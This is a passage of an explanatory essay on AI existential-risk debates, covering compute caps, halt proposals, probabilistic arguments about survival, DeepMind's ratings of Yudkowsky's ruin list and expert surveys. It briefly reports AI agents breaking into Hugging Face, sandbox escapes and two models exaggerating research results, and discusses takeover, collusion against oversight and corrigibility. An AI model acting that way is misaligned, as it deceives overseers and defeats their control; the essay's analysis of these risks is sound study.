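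Much of the enforcement could happen inside the chips. An AI chip can sign messages with a secret cryptographic key, which lets an inspector check the chip's location. If a chip returns a signed reply within a hundredth of a second, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away, because the message can't travel faster than light. Chips could also be designed to connect only to chips in an approved group, or to stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed their permission. Since only a few companies make these chips, Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps without looking at anyone's data or models.

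In his example of how this could start, the US government asks every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop training runs above the cap. It then urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift its own pause if they refuse. This condition would reassure Americans who fear falling behind, but it would also let a single uncooperative country end the halt.

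### What people would get instead of AGI

Aguirre wants people to build what he calls "Tool AI", which he thinks could provide nearly everything they hope to get from AGI. DeepMind's AlphaFold used about one hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, and biologists who have tools like it don't need an artificial biologist. Developers could also combine several limited systems, keep people in charge of the important decisions, and in some cases prove mathematically that a person can always shut the combined system down. He concedes that slower progress on curing diseases would be a real drawback, but argues that most people could still enjoy the benefits of AGI later if it ever became safe to build.

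The boundary around Tool AI may be hard to keep. Aguirre admits in a footnote that improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others, and that it may be difficult to build a capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A company could sell a passive chatbot under the lighter rules, and a customer could make it autonomous by running it in a loop that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out each answer. His rules would also have to reverse a trend. When he wrote, customers were already paying for autonomy, and companies were working hard on it and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent".

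### The three plans compared

| | What must stop | Who must stop it | For how long | What happens afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, AIs that improve AIs, AIs that can break out, and unbounded AIs | National regulators, then an international agency | At least 20 years | A science of intelligence, then transformative AI under human control |
| *The Compendium* | The race to AGI | Citizens who press their governments, then global institutions | No fixed term | Humanity develops technology carefully and justly, once it has institutions mature enough to do so |
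| *Keep the Future Human* | Superintelligence, and AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent without guarantees of safety | National governments, using courts, regulators and chip controls, under international agreements | Until AGI can be safe and humanity has chosen it deliberately | Perhaps controllable AGI, or even a decision to let machines run the world |

Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path* as more centralized than his own plan and more reliant on prohibitions. He would endorse it too, but thinks it needs even more political will than his. His gentler incentives could probably start sooner, while ControlAI's bans leave companies less room to argue that their system is an exception.

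Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, none of the three roadmaps relies on smarter humans to solve alignment. One reader of *A Narrow Path* thought its summary was essentially right, objecting only that it should end with a phase for enhancing human intelligence.

### Better algorithms and smaller data centers

Another reader said the main weakness of *A Narrow Path* is algorithmic progress, which regulators can't easily block by watching large data centers. MIRI's draft restricts research on algorithms for this reason, but none of Aguirre's four measures does.

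Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He acknowledges that a limit on computation wouldn't be useful for very long if the same were true of the most capable AIs. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about five years and fall below even his threshold for reporting.

Over a 20-year ban, a yearly factor of 2.5 compounds to about 90 million, so work that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 10¹⁷, or two minutes on one H100 chip. The trend may well slow long before then, but a regulator with a fixed limit would struggle even if progress were much slower. Aguirre would lower the caps as algorithms improved, and expects that governments may eventually have to regulate AIs by their abilities or risks instead. He thinks the plan would still gain valuable time.

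In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti calls computing power the best available proxy for intelligence but says people can't rely on it alone. He mentions o1, which became more capable partly by using more computation when it answered questions. A limit on training doesn't capture that, which is why ControlAI's bans also cover models below the licensing thresholds. The bans make dangerous work illegal on any number of chips, but they don't help a regulator find it. *A Narrow Path* shares this difficulty with MIRI's draft and has fewer methods for investigating researchers.

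### Whether the plan would work in China

*Local detours on a narrow path* examines what would happen if China signed a treaty based on ControlAI's plan. The plan assumes that regulators can act independently of politicians. The essay argues that this is unrealistic in a one-party state, where officials may press a regulator to overlook first a late report and then an entire training run.

Local governments could also protect a successful AI company because it brings them growth and prestige. Officials in Hebei and Shandong did something similar after China began a campaign against air pollution in 2013, underreporting emissions and disabling monitoring equipment until the central government sent its own inspectors. A company might also cheat by training several models, each too small to need a license, and combining them.

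The essay treats an agreement with China as still possible. China's civil nuclear industry has a good record even though its regulators answer to ministries led by the Communist Party, and international inspectors work alongside them. A treaty could therefore require competence and outside checks instead of the independence ControlAI asked for. Keeping China's leaders committed would be harder. Dependence on imported chips gives them a strong reason to stay in the agreement, but that reason weakens as China's own chip factories improve. The essay notes that the United States and Russia have also left arms treaties that no longer suited them, and that American companies and politicians may currently be the greater obstacle.

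### Public support and newer plans

Some ideas from the roadmaps have since gained support. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports a poll that accompanied the October 2025 statement against superintelligence. In the poll, 64% of people agreed with the statement's conditions and only 5% favored the status quo. This agreement doesn't show how many people would accept higher prices or slower medical progress to get a ban.

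Supporters don't all describe the demand as a ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He sees it as a request for adequate safety measures before anyone builds something that its developers think could cause extinction. Aguirre's licenses follow the same logic. A politician may find it easier to defend a safety standard than a prohibition, even if no company can currently meet it.

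The Sanders and Casar bill does use the word "ban", and it defines superintelligence broadly. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, the definition covers AI that matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks, as well as AI that exceeds them. The bill would therefore stop much of what most people call AGI, which brings it close to Aguirre's position.

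In July 2026, another group of pessimists, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence rather than banning it. Its "Plan A" would slow development so that superintelligence arrives in about 2040, when the world might be ready for it. The plan relies on a verified agreement between the United States and China that would forbid rapid progress driven by automated AI research but let AI keep improving at closer to its historical pace. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can postpone superintelligence but not prevent it. The group's Daniel Kokotajlo says in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that losing control of AI is more likely than not if the race continues as it is.

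Plan A is also unusual in requiring companies to publish what happens in their largest training data centers, including how they design, train and align their models. Data centers that serve customers would stay private. Researchers everywhere could then look for mistakes and learn from one another's safety work. Yudkowsky's adequate project would keep such information secret. Openness is safer if the agreement covers nearly all the world's large data centers, because people who read the published methods would have nowhere to use them at scale. Otherwise, a government outside the agreement would get the world's best methods without having to develop them.

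## How the requirements combine into a low chance of survival

Plan A works only if two rival governments agree, inspectors can check what both are doing, and researchers solve alignment by about 2040. MIRI's plans need at least as much to go right. Someone can think each step is fairly likely and still expect the whole plan to fail. This is partly why the pessimists' estimates of survival are so low.

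### Soares's list of what has to go right

In 2022 Soares argued that survival is conjunctive, meaning that several things must all go right, and any one failure is enough to cause ruin. He was answering people who thought the reverse, that ruin would take a long series of accidents, and who couldn't see why he was so confident of it. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, counting only ruin from misaligned AI and not from people misusing an aligned one.

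He listed 16 things that have to go right and said there were more. Four concern the outside world. There has to be some way to protect the world with an early AGI, a leading organization has to know of this method and accept it, the organization needs enough time to build and align its system, and no government can make a mistake that stops the organization.

Five of the requirements concern alignment research. Researchers need real influence over how the organization develops its AGI. They must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and their work must be productive. They must be able to build on each other's results, unless they have a great deal of time. They must also do much of the work before there is an AGI to study.

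The other seven concern the organization itself. Its team has to care about alignment in the right way, and its managers have to tell a real solution from a fake one under heavy pressure. Staff have to notice warning signs and have enough standing that others listen. The team must not split up and take the technology elsewhere, and nobody must leak the finished system or, in the years before, the ideas behind it.

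Fixing one of these problems would leave most of the others in place. For example, a complete solution to alignment wouldn't protect anyone if a careless company didn't use it, and without a solution, even a perfectly run company would be using a method that didn't work.

Soares concedes that some items can make up for others. For example, a good enough technical solution might work even in a badly run organization. Humanity might also survive without meeting the listed conditions if engineers emulate human brains before anyone builds AGI, though he isn't hopeful about that either.

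### Multiplying the chances

Let A, B and C stand for alignment, a way to stop other developers, and adequate institutions. The chance of getting all three is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

P(B given A) is the chance that someone stops the other developers in a world that has already solved alignment, which may be very different from the chance today. If the requirements are independent, meeting one doesn't change the chance of meeting the others. At 50% each, humanity would then have a 12.5% chance of meeting all three, so a person who is undecided about each requirement should be fairly sure that humanity will miss at least one.

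Longer lists make the combined chance of survival even lower. If Soares's 16 items were independent and each had an 80% chance of being met, humanity would have less than a 3% chance of meeting them all. Each item would need a chance of about 96% to give humanity even odds.

A second, independent way to survive that also had a 12.5% chance of working would raise humanity's chance of survival to about 23%. Both ways would fail about 77% of the time (0.875 × 0.875), and humanity would survive otherwise.

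The requirements probably aren't independent, because a civilization that handles one of them well is more likely to handle the others well. Suppose there are three requirements and a 30% chance that the world is competent. A competent world has a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, while an incompetent one has a 20% chance. The overall chance of meeting any one requirement is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41%. If the requirements were independent, the chance of meeting all three would be 0.41³, or about 7%. The correct figure is 0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.2³, or about 22%.

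The formula gives the same answer if one uses the right conditional chances. The chance of meeting the first requirement is 41%. A world that meets it is probably competent, so the chance of meeting the second rises to 66%, and after two successes the chance of meeting the third is 83%. The 7% figure is wrong because it uses 41% for all three requirements, ignoring the evidence of competence from earlier successes.

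Soares knows his items are correlated and thinks humanity's general competence is the main link between them. He says adding more problems can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. This is exactly true only if a competent world would solve every problem on the list. In the example, with ten requirements instead of three, the competent world meets all of them only 35% of the time, and the overall chance of survival falls to about 10%. But multiplying ten 41% chances together would give about 1 in 7,500, so he is right that a common cause matters far more than the length of the list.

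His estimate therefore depends much more on one judgment, the chance of a competent world, than on 16. If that chance were 3% instead of 30%, the chance of meeting all three requirements would fall from 22% to about 3%.

### How competent humanity is likely to be

Soares defended his low opinion of humanity in an exchange with Carlsmith, published as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He called COVID-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and bet that the world still wouldn't ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. If governments couldn't overrule the few academics who wanted those experiments, he saw no reason to think they would overrule an enormously profitable AI industry.

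Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but noted that the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl drew strong reactions, though they were much smaller disasters than the pandemic. If a rogue AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans, intense international cooperation and threats to bomb large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough but didn't expect one, because an AI able to do that much damage would probably be able to kill everyone, or would be soon.

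The disagreement matters because a warning of this kind could make humanity more likely to meet several requirements at once. A much milder warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Governments issued declarations and legislators proposed bills, but nobody agreed to stop anything. That response fits Soares's expectations better than Carlsmith's, though Carlsmith was imagining a catastrophe.

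Carlsmith also doubts that humanity's competence links all the requirements. How hard it is to align an AI doesn't depend on how soon AGI arrives or how well governments respond, so even a very competent world could face an unsolvable problem. He thinks the stronger link is that learning that Yudkowsky was right about one of these questions would make it more likely that he was right about the others. Conversely, if humanity met a requirement that the pessimists had thought nearly hopeless, people should take the rest of their estimates less seriously.

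### The logistic success curve

In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber admits that her drone company is in trouble but asks Coral to help anyway, because even raising its chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot to the countries it hopes to serve. Coral answers that effort tends to multiply the odds of success rather than add percentage points.

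The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Coral puts them at a million to one against the company. A few tactful tips might make success five times as likely, or 200,000 to one against, but both chances round to 0.0%. If the company had started with a 15% chance, Coral would happily look for ways to raise it to 30% or 80%. By my calculation, multiplying the odds by five would raise a 15% chance to 47%.

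The log odds are the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by a given factor always adds the same amount to the log odds. A graph of the chance of success against the log odds is an S-shaped logistic curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. The table shows how the chance of success changes when effort doubles the odds.

| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
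|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

The same gain in log odds that raises humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 2% would raise a 50% chance to 67%. A pessimist and an optimist can therefore agree on how useful a piece of research is and still disagree about whether it changes the outcome. Christiano gave the example of a breakthrough that cut his estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and might cut Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The breakthrough would roughly double the odds of survival in both estimates, even though it halves the risk in Christiano's and barely changes it in Yudkowsky's.

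Coral doesn't prove that effort works this way. Christiano described one case in which it would, where alignment research succeeds if its quality passes some threshold and people's uncertainty about that quality follows a logistic distribution. Equal improvements in quality then add equal amounts to the log odds of success, wherever the threshold is.

When every requirement must be met, work on one can look almost worthless until people make progress on the others. Suppose alignment is one of three independent requirements, each with a 10% chance of being met. The chance of survival is then 0.1%, and doubling the chance of alignment raises it to only 0.2%. If the other two requirements each had a 90% chance, the same progress on alignment would raise the chance of survival from about 8% to about 16%.

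### "Death with Dignity"

In April 2022, Yudkowsky applied this idea to humanity in an essay usually called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity wouldn't solve alignment or even try very hard, and proposed that people aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. His pessimism was real, although he published the essay on April Fools' Day and parts of it are jokes.

He measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. A project that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns one bit of dignity, even if both chances round to 0%. People no longer motivated by the hope of winning would still have something worth achieving. Enough bits would save everyone, though he tells readers not to count on it.

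The essay also warns against planning around unlikely assumptions. When someone's plan depends on one, they may argue that everyone is doomed if it is false, so they might as well act as if it were true. Yudkowsky thinks people who reason this way rarely stop at one assumption. With three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, they would be planning for one world in a thousand. He expects that if humanity survives, it will be because people kept working on the situation they really faced and were ready when something turned out easier than expected.

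Christiano agrees with this part in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks that even if alignment turns out to be easy, people who bet on one particular reason it would be easy will probably have picked the wrong one. A researcher commenting on his reply partly disagreed, and thought it reasonable to focus on worlds where alignment is easier, as long as the assumptions aren't wildly implausible.

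*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts that people should maximize the log odds of survival but rejects Yudkowsky's "die with dignity" framing as demotivating and depressing. A losing card player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. Playing to your outs involves much the same behavior as dying with dignity, but the phrase draws attention to the remaining chances instead of the likely defeat.

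Log odds can mislead someone who is unsure how bad the situation is. Suppose a researcher is 90% confident in a bleak view that gives humanity a 0.1% chance of survival, and 10% confident in a hopeful view that gives it a 40% chance. One project would quadruple the odds if the bleak view is right and do nothing otherwise. Another would raise the chance from 40% to 50% if the hopeful view is right and do nothing otherwise. The first adds about 0.3 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, and the second adds a full point. But someone who averaged the gains in log odds across the two views would choose the first project by a wide margin. The researcher can avoid this error by combining the views into one probability before converting it to log odds. The largest gains then often come from worlds where the pessimists are somewhat wrong.

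### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky himself had warned against multiplying together long lists of guessed probabilities. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him about a 50% chance at each, which comes to 1 in 64. When Yudkowsky discussed the forecast in 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. At 50% each, his chance of passing the last two would have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

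Yudkowsky called the error the multiple-stage fallacy and gave three reasons for it. People estimate the probability of later stages from what they believe now, instead of assuming that all the earlier stages have already gone well. They forget other possible ways to reach the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who divides an event into enough stages can make it look unlikely. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Trump didn't need Silver's last stage, because he won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention.

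Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that people frozen at death will one day live again. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out other routes to success because they seemed much less likely. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. He had a point, because one famous failed forecast is weak evidence of how often the method fails.

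But conditional probabilities are hard to estimate even for people who know they need them. A commenter noted that Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that a person's freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become large and successful. In that case researchers would also be more likely to develop a way to revive people. Kaufman would have had to make adjustments like this for about 30 probabilities.

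Soares raised the same objection to Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk, in which catastrophe depends on six premises all being true. A cautious person who gives each of six steps a 50% chance will get 1.6% for almost any subject. If the six items are instead independent ways for something to happen, the same 50% guesses imply 98%. Soares's own quick guesses implied a 77% chance of catastrophe for a three-step version of the argument and 69% for a six-step version.

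The same objection applies to a list of things humanity needs in order to survive. A reader could give each of Soares's 16 items a moderate chance, multiply them, and conclude that humanity is doomed. Soares anticipated this and replied that he doesn't get his estimate by multiplying, since the items are correlated. That is a good defense, but it means the length of the list shouldn't persuade anyone that survival is unlikely. For example, an AI that generates pictures has to get hands, birds, shadows and colors right. Someone could once have listed dozens of such problems and multiplied the chances of solving each one, but training on enough pictures improved all of them.

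Soares suggests checking such estimates by listing what must all happen for each outcome, survival and catastrophe, and comparing the resulting probabilities. Catastrophe, for example, requires that somebody build an AI able to overpower humanity, that the AI have a goal that leads it to do so, and that people fail to stop it. If a person gives each of these a 50% chance and does the same for three requirements of survival, each outcome gets a probability of 12.5%. One of the two has to happen, so the figures should add up to 100%. They add up to only 25%, so some of the guesses were too low or some of the requirements weren't necessary.

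### Several ways to survive

Christiano objects that alignment can also succeed in any of several ways, perhaps more than the ways it can fail. People are already trying to solve alignment, while AIs that are trying to cause trouble will exist only if people have already failed at much of the problem. In his own research he assumes that almost everything goes wrong, but he thinks a lot of humanity's chance of survival comes from scenarios where the problem is easier.

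Christiano also argues that parts of Yudkowsky's case for doom require more than one claim to be true. For example, Yudkowsky says that people can't keep AIs in check by having them examine each other's work. According to Christiano, this requires both that AIs would rather cooperate with each other than compete and that developers couldn't get useful checks by training them to compete. The argument fails if either claim is wrong, and Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of switching between them.

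Several approaches to alignment that are each unlikely to work can together have a much better chance that at least one does. With five independent approaches that each have a 10% chance, that chance is 41%. It is lower if the approaches' success depends on a common cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is fairly easy, in which case each approach independently has a 50% chance, and that otherwise none of them can work. Each approach still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 19%. Correlation therefore makes it less likely that at least one of several approaches works, although it makes it more likely that several requirements all hold.

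Having many approaches to alignment also doesn't remove the other requirements. Suppose humanity has a 41% chance of solving alignment, a 50% chance of stopping other developers, and a 50% chance of having adequate institutions. If these are independent, its chance of meeting all three requirements is about 10%, which is four times what it would be with a single approach to alignment.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might prevent it by banning the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Doom requires all four stories to fail. Its chance can be estimated by multiplying the chance that the first fails by the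 chance that the second fails given that the first did, and so on through the fourth.

Someone who gave each of the four survival stories a 50% chance would put the risk of doom at about 6%. If they instead gave a 50% chance to each of three requirements that must all hold, they would put it at 87.5%. To reach MIRI's 90%, each story would need a chance of only about 2.6%, given that the ones before it had failed. The method has the opposite bias from Soares's list, because people who avoid extreme numbers will make survival look likely. But it can also overestimate the risk if the list leaves out a story. For example, several powerful AIs with different goals might restrain each other without people controlling any of them.

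The two pictures are compatible because each route to survival has its own requirements. The numbers in this table are invented, and each chance is conditional on the earlier steps on the same route succeeding.

| Route | What it needs | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting halt | Governments agree (30%), the halt holds (50%), researchers solve alignment in the time gained (60%) | 9% |
| Careful project | Alignment works in time (20%), the project can stop its rivals (40%), it is well run (40%) | 3% |
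| Easy alignment | Ordinary developers get alignment right with ordinary care | 10% |
| Technical barrier | AI stops improving well short of superintelligence | 5% |

If the routes were independent, humanity's chance of survival would be about 25%. Most of that chance comes from the two routes that require little of anyone, which are roughly what Christiano means by easier worlds. The two sides can therefore agree that careful plans rarely work and still give very different estimates. A pessimist who thinks alignment is hard and expects no technical barrier could lower the probability of each of those two routes to 1%, which would reduce the total to about 14%.

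### When the chance of survival is really low

A list of requirements supports a very low estimate only if each item on it is necessary. Soares offered Carlsmith a sample list of three: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research community that takes the problem seriously and works on it competently. Multiplying their chances of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that the estimate depends on whether humanity needs all three. Humanity might survive with less time, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity still had a 30% chance of survival when one or more requirements were unmet, its overall chance would be about 46%, roughly double the original estimate.

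The pessimists' own history is a reason for caution about treating every listed condition as necessary. Yudkowsky's 2022 list treats a pivotal act by an aligned AI as essential, but a year later MIRI preferred an international halt, which doesn't require such an act. Careless developers still had to be stopped, but an aligned AI was no longer the only way to do it.

The list of routes to survival also has to be nearly complete. Soares told Carlsmith that most of his hope comes from some surprise he hasn't thought of, so even he expects the best chances to lie outside his model. Yudkowsky's reply to this kind of hope is that surprises usually make things worse. A rocket that its engineers misunderstand is more likely to explode early than to reach its target on half the fuel. This is a good reason not to expect a misunderstanding of a particular system to help. It is a weaker reply if the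 mistake is in the argument for doom itself, because that argument is not a design that has to work for people to survive.

Suppose a pessimist's model gives humanity a 1% chance of survival, and that humanity would have a 50% chance if the model is badly wrong. To be 90% sure of doom, the pessimist has to be at least 82% sure of the model. Most of the remaining chance of survival would then come from the possibility that the model is wrong, and making the model more detailed would hardly change the estimate.

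Finally, the chances have to stay low even after earlier successes. How much a success should raise hopes depends on what kind it is. A company that keeps finding and repairing faults in its models, as with the sandbox escapes of 2026, shows that it can react to faults, but not that it can prevent one it has never seen, as the first critical try requires. A company that repeatedly predicted and prevented faults would give a much better reason for optimism.

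A lasting halt would change the chances of meeting the other requirements most. In the version that MIRI hosts, Yudkowsky's 2022 list describes problems that people are "not on course to solve in practice in time", and a halt would provide time. Governments that had agreed on a halt and enforced it for decades would also have shown much of the competence that Soares thinks humanity lacks. If the chance of solving alignment after such a halt were 60%, raising the chance of the halt from 5% to 30% would raise humanity's chance of surviving by this route from 3% to 18%. On these numbers, studying whether governments can agree would help more in judging whether the pessimists are right about this route than adding another technical obstacle to the list.

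## How far AI safety researchers share the pessimism

MIRI's research leadership is more certain of disaster than most people who work on the dangers of AI. Many of these people put the risk far lower but still accept much of Yudkowsky's reasoning. The most detailed evidence of this comes from DeepMind, where eight members of the alignment team went through his list item by item in 2022.

### Eight ratings of the 2022 list

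In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members of the team rated each argument from agree to disagree and added comments, speaking for themselves and not for DeepMind. The paper sorts the arguments that stood out into three groups.

| Response | Items |
|---|---|
| Most agreement | 1 (AI won't stop at human level), 2 (an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over), 8 (abilities spread to unwanted tasks), 14 (some problems first appear when failure is already dangerous), 16 (training for a goal doesn't produce an AI that holds it), 18 (no reliable score for alignment), 23 (corrigibility conflicts with pursuing a goal), 28 (people can't foresee all of a powerful AI's options), 36 (human operators make containment hard) |
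| Most disagreement | 6 (someone must carry out a pivotal act), 24 (researchers confuse two approaches to alignment), 39 (nobody can teach people to notice lethal problems), 42 (a surviving world would already have a plan) |
| Most divided | 4, 5, 7 and 9 (stopping other developers), 13 and 15 (problems that appear late or together), 17, 21 and 22 (motives and how they generalize), 30, 32 and 33 (understanding an AI's work and thoughts), 35 (AIs acting as one), 38, 41 and 43 (the state of the field) |

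The eight may be much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, even though the first row contains both of his basic premises and several of his main technical obstacles. The team warned that people often agreed with an item as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the risk. Many of these answers ended up as "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". The team thought it should have collected two scores for each item, one for the statement and one for its implications.

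Some raters qualified their agreement in comments. On item 14, one mostly agreed but called the item "misleadingly true", because researchers can create similar problems before the first critical try. On item 23, another accepted that corrigibility conflicts with the single-minded pursuit of a goal, but not that every capable AI tends to pursue goals that way. Several mostly agreed with item 26, that people can discover an AI's plot without learning how to build a stronger AI that isn't plotting. One of them added that clear proof of a plot would transform the debate about AI inside the companies and around the world.

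The team agreed that the acute risk period has to end, but strongly objected to the idea in item 6 that a few people would end it with one sudden, unilateral action. One rater thought that only a tiny group wants to build an extremely ambitious AGI, and that most of the world would support not building it. In that case, the rater thought, an AGI would be more useful for explaining the danger or designing better regulation than for a pivotal act. MIRI has since moved somewhat closer to this view.

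Much of the division over items 4 to 9 comes from differing views on whether people can cooperate to hold back AGI. One rater agreed with item 5, that weak AI isn't enough, on the assumption that item 4 is right and cooperation fails. Others accepted items 8 and 9 only if item 5 holds. Someone who changed their mind about cooperation could therefore reject several items without learning anything new about AI. Three of the four people who commented on item 4 were unsure of it. One of them thought Western AI laboratories could feasibly reach an agreement, which might end the danger or at least gain time.

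Eight people from one team can't represent the field, and some of them rated short summaries while others rated the original text. The team also sorted the ratings for each item from agree to disagree, so a column in its tables doesn't show one person's ratings. Readers can't tell whether the same two or three people were skeptical throughout or each person rejected different items.

In a later comment, the person who ran the exercise said they expected the team's ratings still to hold roughly, perhaps with a shift toward disagreement, but hadn't repeated the exercise. They had become somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation because more people had recognized the risks and governance had advanced. They also thought that language models pursued goals surprisingly little for their level of ability, and that AI's ability to deceive lagged a little behind its usefulness for alignment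 research. They warned that this lag could change, and it looks less certain after the 2026 Epoch AI experiment, in which two models exaggerated their research results.

No other group had copied the exercise by the time of that comment. In April 2026, lc, a LessWrong user who isn't an alignment researcher, did something similar alone in *Reevaluating “AGI Ruin” in 2026*. lc (2026) still agreed with most of the list but came away with a distinctly worse opinion of the overall case. lc complained that the argument depends mostly on vague phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", and that current models had developed more as Christiano predicted. One of the DeepMind raters had made the first complaint about item 2, remarking that a lot depended on the words "sufficiently high".

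lc also rejected item 8, which the DeepMind raters had largely accepted. Companies now spend billions of dollars training models in particular skills, and lc argued that the chosen skill improves much faster than the others. A commenter replied that such training gains only a small lead in one field, and that large advances still come from making a model better at everything. Another thought lc had exaggerated Christiano's advantage as a forecaster. According to this commenter, Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to the slow takeoff he used to expect, in which the economy takes four years to double before it first doubles in one.

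### Estimates of the total risk

In May 2021, a year before the list appeared, MIRI's Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied (Bensinger 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). He first asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

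The median answers to the two questions were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. One person gave about 2% for both, and another gave 98% and 96%. The questions asked about a future drastically worse than it might have been, which could include one where everyone lives well but far below what was possible, so the answers aren't estimates of extinction. One respondent noticed this and tried to give answers midway between the two readings.

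A respondent who gave 26% for the first question and 66% for the second explained that even if somebody solved alignment, the company building the AI might apply the solution badly or not at all, and competition might favor developers who skipped it. This is close to the pessimists' claim that a technical solution needs adequate institutions, although the respondent was much less pessimistic than they are.

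MIRI employed about 15% of the people who received the questions and five of the 27 who named an employer. Five people are too few to measure how far MIRI's staff differed from everyone else. In 2017 Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and two university groups would give more than a 10% chance to a risk much like the first one. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from these places who answered, 11 (58%) gave it more than 10%, and Bensinger acknowledged that this cast some doubt on his prediction. At least six of those 11 must have worked outside MIRI, so its staff can't account for all the concern.

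In February 2026, 59 attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field, gave answers that they allowed the organizers to publish. Their median estimate of the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people (15%) gave 70% or more.

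The 2021 and 2026 figures come from different people answering different questions, so they don't show a trend. The 2026 question covers every cause of extinction or disempowerment, and one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. It also combines two very different outcomes. Another respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, and didn't think this would necessarily make the future bad.

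One person's estimate can differ several-fold depending on which outcome it covers. In the discussion of the results, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to extinction. Together, these estimates imply about a 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction.

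Estimates can also differ in what they assume about governments. Someone who accepts MIRI's 90% for a world without a strong government response, but sees a 30% chance of a response that would cut the risk to 10%, would put the overall risk at 66%. That is still far above the summit's median, but closer to it than MIRI's 90% is.

Critics objected to how the organizers chose the guests. One thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and had come partly because they already shared certain ideas. Another listed MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers and Anthropic among the groups with distinct views, and suggested judging such an event by whether it invites the sharpest critics of the consensus, such as Yudkowsky. An attendee replied that about half of the listed groups were decently represented. People who think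 AI is harmless rarely go to a summit on existential security, which makes the guests more pessimistic on average, though a shortage of people from MIRI's circle would make them less so.

The respondents' priorities also differed from MIRI's. Of the 59, 43 wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from seizing power with AI's help. They leaned slightly toward putting less effort into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, mostly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. This doesn't prove that they considered misaligned AI the smaller danger, because some may have thought it already received more attention. Asked to choose up to three fields that deserved significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top, as they now do for MIRI.

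### Safety researchers and other AI researchers

Researchers who don't specialize in safety are less worried, but many still take the risks seriously. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, where "P(doom)" is shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. More than three-quarters agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

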